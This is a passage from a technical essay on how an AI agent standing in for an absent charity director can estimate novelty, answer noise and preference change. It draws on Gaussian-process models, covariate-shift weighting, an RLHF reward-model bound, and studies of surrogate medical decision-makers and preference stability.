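where g is a stable part that never changes and h_t is a part that drifts. *lgpr* (2019), a method for data that follow the same subjects over time, builds its model from such sums. When the parts are independent Gaussian processes, their kernels simply add. Suppose each part supplies half of the prior variance and only h_t fades with time. The three-year-old decision then has a correlation of 0.55 with today's answer, and the variance for the new lawsuit falls to 0.73. However long the director stayed away, the correlation would never drop below 0.5.

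The agent might want to report its doubt about each part separately, and here it can easily go wrong. The variance of a sum is

Var(f) = Var(g) + Var(h) + 2Cov(g, h),

where all the terms describe what the agent believes after it has read the record. Before that, the covariance is zero, because the parts are independent. Afterwards it is usually negative, since the agent has seen only their sum, and the more of an answer it credits to g, the less it can credit to h. *Harnessing Heterogeneity* (2021) writes out the variance for sums of this kind, with a term for every pair of components.

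These cross terms can be large. Suppose the director has just given one answer about a freezer, with σ² = 0.1. The variance of each part is then

0.5 − 0.5²/1.1 = 0.273,

and the covariance is −0.5 × 0.5/1.1 = −0.227. The total is 0.273 + 0.273 − 0.455 = 0.091. An agent that forgot the covariance would put its variance at 0.545, six times too high. In fact it knows her present view of freezers well, but has little idea how much of that view will last.

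The best guess is easier to divide, because the guesses for the components add up to the guess for the whole. *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (2017) gives the formula for estimating one component from noisy observations of the sum. In the example, an answer of 1.1 leads to a guess of 0.5 for the stable part and 0.5 for the changing part.

To separate g from h_t, the agent needs answers to the same question from different times. Forty answers about the freezer on one day would only reduce the variance of g from 0.273 to 0.251. Ten answers spread so far apart that h_t had changed completely between them would reduce it to 0.054. The charity's record helps somewhat because it covers three years and contains many similar requests. A record of one busy month would hardly help, however many answers it contained.

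### When one change affects every answer

The sum also lets the agent make a separate assumption about how changes spread. In the multiplied kernel, one measure of similarity determines both how much an answer about freezers informs the agent about outings and how far a change in the director's view of freezers extends to outings. The two need not match. Her views on freezers and outings may have little in common, but if she comes back from her travels worried about money, she may become stricter about both.

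In the simplest version, h_t is the same for every request, so f_t(x) = g(x) + h_t. Suppose she ruled on freezers and outings before she left, and the agent learned her answers without noise. If she now answers the freezer question again, the agent can calculate her present answer on outings:

outings now = outings then + (freezers now − freezers then).

The difference in brackets is the change in h_t, and it applies to every other answer in the record. The agent has become certain about outings without asking about them. *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling* (2024) notes that, without noise, the variance of a sum model can be zero at unobserved points. It also notes that multiplied kernels can fall quickly to zero as two points move apart, while added ones do not.

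With noise, the agent learns less, but still a good deal. Suppose it knew her support for freezers and for outings with a variance of 0.05 each when she left, and her support for lawsuits with a variance of 0.75. Let these three uncertainties be unrelated, and let twelve weeks add a change with a variance of 0.5, this time under the added-uncertainty rule. She telephones in week 12 and answers the freezer question, with a noise variance of 0.1. Her answer differs from the old estimate by the change, plus an error with variance 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The variance of the change therefore falls from 0.5 to

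0.5 × 0.15/0.65 = 0.115.

| | Before the call | After, if all requests share one change | After, if each kind changes separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezers | 0.55 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Outings | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.55 |
| Lawsuits | 1.25 | 0.865 | 1.25 |

If the change is shared across all kinds of request, repeating one question about freezers brings the whole record nearly up to date. It also removes most of the doubt about lawsuits that comes from change, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from novelty. If each kind of request changes separately, repeating the question updates only the answers about freezers.

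Assuming a shared change can therefore make the agent badly overconfident. If the director has turned against outings alone, a reassuring answer about freezers will lower the agent's stated variance for outings to 0.165, when it should still be 0.55, and the agent will approve them. A compromise is to include both a shared change and a separate one for each kind of request, and to estimate their sizes from the record. But the agent must then estimate more quantities from the same 200 decisions. When the record is too small for that, it is safer to assume that changes are mostly separate, because the agent will then only ask a few extra questions.

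### Time as a covariate that cannot be revisited

Both models treat time as one more input. *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Krause and Ong, 2011) had already used a single Gaussian process over actions and the conditions in which someone takes them, with a kernel for each. Time can be one of those conditions. The director then has one fixed function f(x, t) of the situation and the date, and a change in her preferences is a difference between its values at two dates.

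Seen this way, preference change becomes a covariate shift along the time axis. The agent learned from requests dated before the principal left and must decide requests dated afterwards. This relabelling doesn't solve the problem, because Shimodaira's reweighting needs recorded cases that overlap in date with the new requests, and there are none.

No one can ask the director today what she would have said in week 6. On her return she could describe what she remembers thinking, but that would be a present answer about the past, and everything since may have influenced it. Other gaps in the record can be filled. If she has ruled on freezers at £1,000 and £2,000, a request for £1,500 falls between them. If the agent lacks an answer at £5,000, it can ask the next time she telephones. Bardou and colleagues give this difference as their first reason why time is more than an extra dimension. A program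 can test any situation, but only at the present moment.

The present therefore always lies at or beyond the end of the record. A new answer brings the record up to date, but by the next day the agent is extrapolating again. Nyikosa and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process predicts well only about one length-scale past its last observation, after which its predictions return to the prior. If the length-scale is the time in which the correlation falls to 37%, a director who changes by 0.11 a week has a length-scale of about 17 weeks, which covers a twelve-week absence but not a six-month one. Because the agent is extrapolating, it must also rely on an assumption about how her preferences change, such as steady drift or a stable core, and data from before she left cannot confirm that the assumption still holds.

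When she returns, her answers will also help the agent estimate what she wanted while she was away. Under the multiplied kernel, with the same rate of change and one freezer answer from the day she left, the variance for a freezer request in week 6 is 0.545. If she answers the same question again in week 12, week 6 lies between two answers, and its variance falls to 0.375. The agent can then judge more accurately which of the decisions it has already made she would have made herself.

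## Measuring how far a situation lies from the record

The agent needs to hear from the director to find out whether her preferences have changed, and she is out of reach. Novelty is easier to measure because it depends only on the situations. The agent can compare the new requests in the post with the old ones in the record while she is away.

### Comparing the old mix with the new

Let p(x) be how common requests like x are in the record, and q(x) how common they are in the new post. The density ratio is

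w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

A ratio of 1 means a kind of request is as common as it used to be, and a ratio of 3 means it is three times as common. For quantities that vary continuously, such as sums of money, p and q are probability densities, which is where the ratio gets its name.

Take 100 old answers, 90 about familiar kinds of request and 10 about novel kinds that the director had met only once each. By week 12 the post is 40% familiar and 60% novel, spread over the same kinds. The ratios are

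- familiar: 0.40/0.90 = 0.444
- novel: 0.60/0.10 = 6

Importance weighting, which is Shimodaira's remedy for covariate shift, multiplies each old case by its ratio so that the record can stand in for the new post. Suppose the agent tests itself by hiding each old answer in turn and predicting it from the rest, and gets 5% of the familiar ones and 40% of the novel ones wrong. The plain average error is 8.5%. The weighted average is

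0.9 × 0.444 × 5% + 0.1 × 6 × 40% = 26%.

These are the error rates for weeks 1 and 12 in the earlier example, where the director never changes. The agent has now worked out the week 12 rate without seeing any of her answers to the new requests.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) sets out the two conditions on which the calculation depends. The director must still answer each request as before, and every kind of request in the new post must also occur in the record.

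Real requests differ in too many ways for the agent to count how often each kind occurs. It can instead train a classifier to tell new requests from old ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a request a probability c of being new, then that request is an estimated c/(1 − c) times as common among new requests as among old ones.

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, distinguish two problems with the weighted average. Errors in the estimated ratios can introduce a bias that more data will not remove, and ratios that are correct but very uneven make the result unstable because a few old cases dominate it. Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratios and require them to average 1 over the old data, as true ratios must (here, 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 6 = 1). They can also require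 the weighted old data to match the new data on chosen averages, which for the charity might include the average sum requested.

Enabe and Provasi's method comes with a guarantee about the error on new data, which failed once in their tests. How often it held across different splits of the data depended on how far the mix of outcomes had shifted. They conclude that the guarantee was sound but the data violated the assumption that only the inputs change. A director who changed her mind would also violate this assumption, and the agent could not tell from the weights because it calculates them without her answers.

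### How much evidence the weights leave

Uneven weights make the record less informative. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which estimates how many cases drawn from the new mix would be worth as much as the weighted old ones. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* explains it by its extremes. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) points out that n equal weights give an effective sample size of n, while a single case that carries all the weight gives 1. In the example it is

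100²/(90 × 0.444² + 10 × 6²) = 10,000/377.8, or about 26.

The director has not changed, but her 100 answers now count as only about 26 because ten of them carry 60% of the weight. An agent that knew only this total might blame the age of the record, since a half-life of just over six weeks would reduce the weight of 100 answers by as much in twelve weeks. The uneven weighting gives the estimated error of 26% a standard error of about 9 percentage points, roughly what 26 fresh answers would give. With 100 fresh answers, it would be about 4.

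The formula also helps the agent decide what to ask if the director calls. Ninety more answers about familiar kinds of request would raise the effective sample size only from 26 to 27, while ten more about novel kinds would raise it to 51.

Without new answers, the agent can make the weights less uneven by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the large weights most. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* suggests choosing λ to reach a target effective sample size. With λ = 0.5, the example's weights become 0.667 and 2.45, and the effective sample size rises to 71. This makes the error estimate steadier, but the weighted record now represents a post that is only 29% novel, so the estimate falls from 26% to 15% and no longer describes the actual post.

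*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that extreme weights may make a predictor depend on a single old case. It adds that the standard guarantees for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, which it often isn't in practice.

Describing each request in more detail makes the problem worse, because each extra feature is another way the old and new cases could differ. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in large samples, adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size as a share of the data. If the charity's requests had a second feature, independent of the first, that had shifted just as much, the share would fall from 26% to 7%. They therefore recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. This is good advice if the agent knows which features the director ignores. It can safely drop the day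 of the week a letter arrived, but not the purpose of the grant.

### Requests without a precedent

For the tenants' lawsuit, p(x) is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. Weighting can't help because there is no old answer to weight.

The effective sample size can miss such a gap. Suppose lawsuits, which are absent from the record, make up 10% of the new post, and the rest has the same make-up as the record. Every old case then has a weight of 0.9, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100 out of 100, even though the agent has no evidence about a tenth of its decisions. The average weight of 0.9 reveals the gap, but Enabe and Provasi assume that there are no such gaps, and their method would hide this one by forcing the average to 1. The agent should therefore estimate separately what share of new requests has no precedent.

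Even where the ratio exists, it doesn't measure how novel a particular request is. To decide on that request, the agent needs to know how much relevant information the record contains. If freezers rose from 20% to 80% of the post, their ratio would be 4, although the agent might have dozens of freezer decisions to go by. If the record held 10,000 answers in the same 90 to 10 split, the novel kinds would still have a ratio of 6, but the agent would have 1,000 answers about them.

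### Distance and disagreement

The simplest such measure is the distance from a request to the most similar one in the record, or the average distance to the five or ten most similar. Gaussian-process variance, excluding the part due to time, refines this by also accounting for how many similar cases there are and how noisy the answers were. Unlike the density ratio, a distance is finite even for requests with no precedent, such as a lawsuit, so the agent can still rank them.

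How well a distance measure works depends on what the agent counts as similar. Suppose the agent compares requests by applicant, sum, season and purpose, and counts the differences. Last winter a food bank asked for £1,500 for a freezer. This winter it asks for £1,500 to sue its landlord, so the new request differs from the old one only in purpose. A scout group's request for £900 for a freezer in June differs in applicant, sum and season. By this count the lawsuit is closer to the record, but the director would probably find the scouts' request much easier to decide. The agent could give purpose more weight, but it would need to know that purpose matters more to her, and it can learn that only from her answers.

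Ensembles avoid some of this difficulty. An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same record, each with a different random starting point or a different sample of the cases. The agent compares their predictions for a new request and treats disagreement as a sign that the record doesn't settle how to handle it. An unusual format alone won't trigger a warning if every model has learned to ignore it.

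But agreement among models trained on the same record is only weak evidence that a request is familiar, because the models can share a mistake. If all the food banks' past requests were for equipment, every model may have learned to approve any request from a food bank, and they will all approve the food bank's lawsuit. Disagreement doesn't prove that a request is novel either. Where the director's answers are erratic, as with museum trips, models trained on different samples of them will differ even though the record has many precedents.

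All these measures fail when the description omits the feature the principal cares about. Suppose the food bank has started to charge for its parcels, and the director would never fund a group that charges. If the agent records only the applicant, the item and the sum, the food bank's new request for a freezer is recorded identically to its old ones. The distance is zero, the density ratio is unaffected, and an ensemble's predictions differ no more than they did for the old requests.

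With the earlier numbers, if the agent's description left out whatever distinguishes the novel requests from the familiar ones, all the weights would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 100. The agent would expect to get 8.5% of its decisions wrong but would actually get 26% wrong.

Each feature added to the comparison can lower the effective sample size and make more requests look new. A reasonable compromise between this and the precaution of recording more is to keep each letter in full but compare requests only on the few features that seem to affect the director's answers. She can name some of these before she leaves, though probably not all. If she turns out to care about something else, the agent can go back to the letters and look for it.

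### A bound on reward-model error

The agent's forecast of 26% errors relied on knowing its error rate for each kind of request. A result about language models puts an upper limit on the average error using less information. Developers often fit these models to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's judgements of sample responses, then train the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly. The language model may then produce responses unlike any that people judged, so the reward model is in the same position as the charity's agent.

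Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward model's average error in use:

average error in use ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data).

The multiplier C is the coverage coefficient, the square root of the average squared density ratio over the training data. Its square is therefore the size of the training data divided by the effective sample size. In the charity's example, the average squared ratio is 3.78, so C is 1.94. If the new mix were the same as the old, C would be 1.

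For yes-or-no decisions, a wrong decision counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0. The mean squared error on the record is then 0.085, its square root is 0.29, and the bound is 1.94 × 0.29 = 0.57. If the agent's error rate on the record is accurate, it can be certain that it will get no more than 57% of the new requests wrong on average. The actual figure is 26%. The bound is much higher because it allows for the worst case, in which errors are largest where the ratio is highest.

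A large C therefore makes a low error on the record less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the agent is doing badly. Any single decision could still be wrong when C is small, because the bound concerns an average. If lawsuits were rare enough, an agent could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the bound. If the new post contained a kind of request that the record lacked, C would be infinite and the bound would not apply.

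The training error is also hard to measure. Tang and colleagues define it as the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward, and note that developers usually cannot observe this gap directly because people only say which of two responses they prefer. The charity's agent has a similar problem, because the director's yes or no is only a noisy indication of her underlying answer.

"Reward shift" in the paper's title could mislead a reader who is looking for preference change. The term refers to the mismatch between the responses on which the reward model was trained and those it later has to score, together with the reward model's own error. The true reward stays fixed throughout. If the director did change, the agent would have to add a second term:

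average error in use ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the record) + average change in her answers over the new mix.

A shift in the mix of situations multiplies the errors the agent already makes, while a change in the director's preferences adds errors even if the agent had learned her old preferences perfectly. The agent can get the multiplier C from the density ratios, but it needs new answers from her to estimate the added term.

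Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in users' prompts and one for the change in the language model's responses. Suppose the charity's agent began to offer loans and part-payments, which the director seldom used, and its mix of responses to each kind of request shifted as much as the mix of requests. The limit on C would rise from 1.94 to 3.78. The agent has less control over its incoming post than over its own behaviour, but it could avoid this increase by keeping to the kinds of response she used, however unusual the requests became.

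### Relatives who predict patients' choices

When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors in many places turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask patients who can still answer what treatment they would want in imaginary medical situations. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers. Because both answer at about the same time, changes in the patient's preferences can explain very little of the surrogate's error. Other studies measure those changes by asking patients the same questions again months or years later.

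*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, even though almost no time had passed between the patient's answer and theirs. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

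Novelty may explain this, since few patients have ever had to decide about life support. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) provide some support for that view in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* In the subset of scenarios they analysed, surrogates were right 78% of the time. The paper suggests that many of these scenarios were easier, because they concerned the patient's current health or conditions and treatments familiar to the public, such as coma and resuscitation.

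But on the same scenarios, surrogates' knowledge of their own relatives gave them no overall advantage over a rule based only on what most Americans want. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for surrogates.

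In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a single study with the same title as the review, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked about increasingly unusual choices. They interviewed 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in a hospital emergency department, starting with the patient, and asked each person to choose treatment for an imagined stroke. The standard option was a clot-dissolving drug. The alternatives were no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, an ordinary clinical trial, and an adaptive trial, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often always guessing the patients' most common answer would have been right.

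| Drug or… | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| clot removal | 87% | 90.5% |
| ordinary trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| adaptive trial | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates' accuracy fell as the choices became less familiar, as one would expect if novelty causes errors. However, the patients' own answers also became more evenly divided, which makes any prediction harder. In every row, surrogates were slightly less accurate than if they had predicted the most common answer for every patient, although nobody could have known that answer for certain before asking the patients. Their success with the standard drug may therefore show only that nearly everyone wants it. Their average certainty fell from 8.4 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale while their accuracy fell by almost half, so they had some sense of which choices were harder but greatly underestimated the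 difference.

Later work gives similar averages. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on people who had dementia or were asked to imagine having it, and found that surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. In one study of 60 pairs, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 51% of the time for the patient's current health, 36% for severe stroke and coma, and 30% for cancer. Another study, of 235 pairs, found 71% accuracy for severe dementia but 36% for stroke, so accuracy can vary as much between two imagined conditions as between a present condition and an imagined one.

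The evidence on whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate is mixed. Unlike the 2006 review, Clayton and colleagues found five studies in which discussion or other planning improved accuracy. In another experiment, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. Although the experiment had only 14 pairs, it suggests that some errors arise because surrogates cannot picture the situation, however well they know the person.

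People also make errors about matters that don't require imagining a medical situation. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over with those of their partners. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% matched their partner's answer exactly. 42% were wrong even about whether their partner considered it important to choose where to die. They were most accurate about whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after an accident or stroke with little hope of recovery, a much less ordinary situation. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who claimed to know them very well scored higher, but by less than one question out of eleven.

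People may fill such gaps with their own preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates tended to project their own life stories onto relatives, even when researchers told them to take the relative's point of view.

The 32% error in the 2006 review therefore combines novelty with answer noise and with ignorance of things the surrogate could have learned years earlier, so it doesn't measure novelty alone. Before the director leaves, the charity's agent could partly distinguish these causes by predicting her next 50 decisions and recording its errors separately for familiar and unusual requests. Without this baseline, the agent might attribute to her absence mistakes it would have made on the day she left.

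## Measuring preference change by repeating old questions

Surrogates mispredict about a third of patients' choices even when no time has passed, so a wrong prediction is poor evidence that someone has changed. The agent can instead test for change by repeating a question the director has already answered and comparing her two answers. Because the situation is the same both times, a difference must come from a change in her preferences or noise in her answers, not from novelty.

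The situation has to be the same in every way that matters to her, including the charity's reserves, so the agent should ask her to decide on the original facts.

She may also remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would hide both noise and change. The agent can make this less likely by mixing old requests with new ones and altering details she doesn't care about, such as the applicant's name.

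### Removing the noise

Suppose the agent repeats 100 old requests to the director after a week, when her views have probably not changed, and 12 of her answers differ from her original ones. After twelve weeks it repeats another 100, and 25 answers differ. Some of those 25 differences must be noise, but subtracting 12 from 25 underestimates the number of real changes, because noise also hides some of them. For example, a director who has turned against freezers may still approve one on a generous day.

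Let n be the rate of disagreement over the short gap, D the rate over the long gap, and c the share of questions on which her underlying answer has reversed. Where it hasn't reversed, her two answers disagree at rate n. Where it has, noise makes them agree at rate n, so they disagree at rate 1 − n. Together,

D = (1 − c)n + c(1 − n),

and solving for c gives

c = (D − n)/(1 − 2n) = (0.25 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.24) = 17%.

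With 100 pairs of answers at each gap, this estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

The formula assumes that nothing changed during the short gap. If something did, n includes some real change and c comes out too low. But if the gap is so short that she remembers her answers, n is too low and c too high. The agent can partly check for these errors by repeating questions after gaps of several lengths. Noise adds the same amount of disagreement at every gap, whereas lasting changes accumulate. The agent can therefore estimate n by extending the trend back to a gap of zero.

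The formula also treats every change as a complete reversal, but often her chance of saying yes will only have shifted, say from p to q. The disagreement between the two dates then exceeds their average noise by (p − q)². A fall from 90% to 60% adds 9 percentage points of disagreement, but a fall from 90% to 80% adds only 1, and the agent would need thousands of repeated questions to detect it.

Finally, the formula assumes equal noise on every question. Suppose half the questions are clear and produce no noise, while the other half are close calls on which her answers disagree 24% of the time. The average is still 12%. A D of 25% would then mean that 25% of her answers had reversed if all the real changes were on close calls, but only 13% if they were all on clear questions. The agent can avoid this error by measuring n and D separately for each kind of question.

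### How often people contradict themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers vary over two weeks. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years of life to be gained and time on the waiting list. Participants could take part in ten sessions. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients switched from left to right and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

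The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people and showed them each of the six pairs twice per session. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided opinion. Only 5 of the 52 answered all six pairs consistently.

These percentages need converting before they go into the formula. Someone who chooses patient A in 8 sessions out of 10 gives her usual answer 80% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random disagree 36% of the time. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply an n of roughly 20% for the divisive pairs and under 2% for the others. The table applies the formula to a disagreement rate of 25% after a long gap.

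| Disagreement over a short gap (n) | Disagreement over a long gap (D) | Share truly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (clear questions) | 25% | 24% |
| 12% | 25% | 17% |
| 20% (divisive questions) | 25% | 8% |

The short-gap rate is therefore a noise floor, and later disagreement counts as evidence of change only if it exceeds that rate. If the director contradicted herself on a fifth of her closest decisions after twelve weeks, that would not be a sign that she had changed, but an agent without a noise floor would report a change of 20%.

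At the extreme, she may be indifferent, with a 50% chance of saying yes. Her later answer will then match her earlier one half the time, whatever she thinks now. In the formula, n is 50%, so the denominator is zero and c can't be estimated. Questions on which she has a clear preference are better tests for change, though a change may show up first on close calls, which those questions would miss.

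Most of the noise seems to come from close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the divisive pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were closer answered less consistently. Carelessness was a less likely cause, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a message asked them to confirm a decision, they went back and changed it less than 2% of the time.

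Some of the variation may have been real change within the fortnight. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all pairs of patients. Models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on 89%, and models of two different people on 73%. They take this as evidence that people's way of deciding changes between sessions. But for an agent planning for a twelve-week absence, a mood that passes within days is noise, because it is a poor guide to what she will want in week 12.

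The participants were also deciding about strangers, with nothing at stake. A director spending her own charity's money may be more consistent, so the agent should measure her inconsistency rather than assume the 20% figure applies to her.

### How stable end-of-life preferences are

Doctors also rely on old answers when they use an advance directive, in which a person records which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Whether doctors should follow it years later depends partly on how often people change their minds, which several studies have measured by tracking patients.

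*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-year study of people in the Netherlands with advance directives. The participants were 4,463 members of an association that supports a self-chosen end of life, and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association whose directive rejects both futile treatment and euthanasia. Every 18 months, participants reported whether they had been through a major event, such as a change in their health or the death of someone close. Those who had were asked whether their end-of-life preferences had changed. In all four rounds, about 97% to 98% said their preferences were the same or stronger, no more than 1.6% said they had changed, and the rest were in doubt.

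These figures probably overstate stability, as van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge, because participants judged for themselves whether they had changed instead of answering the old questions again. Someone whose views have shifted gradually may sincerely report no change. In each round, 6% to 10% of the first association's members had altered their directive or written a new one, although new versions of the forms may explain some of this. People who write directives may also have firmer views than most. Only those who had been through an event answered the question about change, so the study can't show whether events made change more likely.

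Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) repeated their questions in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, and one of their intervals was as long as the director's absence. They interviewed 82 frail people in London, aged 65 or over, who had recently been acutely ill, and questioned them again after 12 and 24 weeks; 64 completed the study. Participants rated six aims of care, including living longer, staying independent and avoiding hospital, from 0 to 4, and then chose the most important one.

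Ratings were much more stable than rankings. For five of the six aims, at least 80% of participants kept their rating within one point throughout. For the sixth, living longer, 61% did. But the aim participants ranked first changed at 66% of opportunities, and 82% of participants changed it at least once.

Some of the 66% change in answers over twelve weeks may not reflect a change in priorities. Most participants rated five of the six aims as important, and many struggled to pick one. If they had picked at random, their choice would have changed 83% of the time even with constant preferences. Etkind and colleagues had not established how consistent the answers were over a short gap, so nobody can tell how much of the 66% was real. For the charity, this is a reason to repeat questions about particular grants rather than ask the director which cause matters most to her.

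The largest body of evidence is *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. The length of follow-up made almost no difference, and the time between rounds had no statistically significant effect.

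Murali and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly dynamic and that asking infrequently misses many of the changes. But answer noise would produce the same pattern. If a study counts everyone who ever gives a different answer, each extra round can add people whose answers differed only because of noise. The table shows what share of people would seem to change if no one's preferences changed and each question had only two possible answers.

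| Rounds of questions | Noise of 12% | Noise of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 23% | 38% |
| 7 | 37% | 57% |

The studies in the review had between two and seven rounds. If answers were as noisy as in the divisive kidney decisions, noise alone would make more than half of the patients seem unstable over seven rounds. Real changes that soon reverse would also produce this pattern, and may well occur in people whose health and hopes fluctuate. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without a noise floor for each study.

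### Elapsed time or events

If preferences drifted at a steady rate, longer studies should find more change. In the regression by Murali and colleagues, the estimated effect of follow-up length was zero, and an extra year was unlikely to add more than about 8 percentage points. The effect of the time between rounds was less clear, with an estimated rise of 5 points per month and a margin of error from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. Murali and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had only 15 studies.

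The evidence linking preference changes to events is somewhat better. Several studies in the review linked changed preferences to patients' health, their emotional state, or how well they understood their prognosis. Etkind and colleagues also interviewed 17 of their participants in depth and found that changes in preference usually followed a new awareness of their health. One woman cared less about independence once she realised that she couldn't cope alone. But good and bad experiences of care more often confirmed what people already wanted. Van Wijmen and colleagues found little reported change even after serious events, and the earlier studies they cite have conflicting results on whether worsening health makes people want more treatment or less.

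Many of these studies also didn't hold the situation fixed. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found that most measured preferences about participants' real circumstances at the time, not about a fixed imaginary case. Suppose a woman wants to be resuscitated while she is fairly well, and no longer wants it once she is dying. If both answers are about her current condition, her preference may have been the same throughout, to be resuscitated only if she had a good chance of recovery. To detect preference change, a researcher would have to ask her both times about the same imagined illness.

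Only eight of the 39 studies measured preferences before and after a particular event, and four of those concerned treatment for depression. Robinson and colleagues recommend that researchers combine the existing evidence to identify events that should prompt doctors to ask again. For now, the evidence gives an agent some reason to consider what has happened to its principal as well as how long she has been away, but it doesn't provide rates of change the agent could use.

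### Discarding the record after a surprise

When fresh answers arrive, the agent can use them to detect a change as it happens. Brunzema and colleagues designed their event-triggered method for this purpose. It uses a Gaussian process without a time factor, so it treats all recorded answers as fully current until a new answer differs too much from its prediction. Then it discards everything except that answer and starts again.

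To decide what counts as too much, let μ(x) be the model's best guess for situation x, s(x) the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the underlying answer, and σ the standard deviation of the answer noise. The method discards the record if

|y − μ(x)| > m · s(x) + m · σ.

The first term on the right allows for novelty, since s(x) is large when the record holds little about similar situations. The second allows for noise. The multiplier is

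m = √(2 ln(π²k²/(3δ))),

where k counts the answers since the last reset, including the new one, and δ limits the risk of a false alarm. If nothing ever changes and the model's other assumptions hold, the chance that the method ever discards the record is at most δ. The multiplier grows slowly with k because every new answer is another opportunity for a false alarm.

Suppose the record holds 40 recent scores for freezers, averaging 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.1. Let the correlation between freezers and lawsuits again be 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the multiplier for the next answer is 4.67. The director now gives a score of −0.5, first for a freezer and then, in a separate case, for a lawsuit.

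| | Freezer | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Size of the miss | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Largest miss allowed | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Discard the record? | Yes | No |

The same score leads to opposite decisions for the freezer and the lawsuit. Neither novelty nor noise plausibly explains such a large miss on the freezer, but the agent knew so little about the lawsuit that it can just learn from the answer.

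Brunzema and colleagues compared the event trigger with other methods that seek the best option while conditions change. On artificial data with a steady rate of change, it always did better than a method that discards the record at regular intervals, even though that method was given the true rate. The return-to-prior rule did best when it was also given the true rate, but did worse than the event trigger when given a wrong one. The event trigger also beat return to prior on the temperature readings that Bogunovic and colleagues had used. On the cart with a pole, where friction suddenly rose by a factor of 2.5, the event trigger had the lowest regret of all the methods, including the one that adds uncertainty. The choice of δ hardly mattered. In one test, average regret stayed between 269 and 280 as δ rose from 0.005 to 0.5.

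High noise weakens the method. In a test with two sudden changes and noise as large as the variation being learned, it reliably detected the first change but caught the second only about half the time. The method also checks only the situation the latest answer concerns. If the director has turned against outings and the agent asks only about freezers, nothing will trigger a reset. And when a freezer answer does trigger one, the agent loses its record of outings decisions too, even if her views on outings haven't changed. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that future versions might discard less than the whole record.

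For the charity, the method works best if the director gives scores. If the director only approves or refuses, the agent should wait for a short run of surprising answers, because a single refusal of a freezer is unremarkable from someone who refuses 5% of them. Two refusals in a row would happen by chance once in 400 times, and three once in 8,000.

### While no answers arrive

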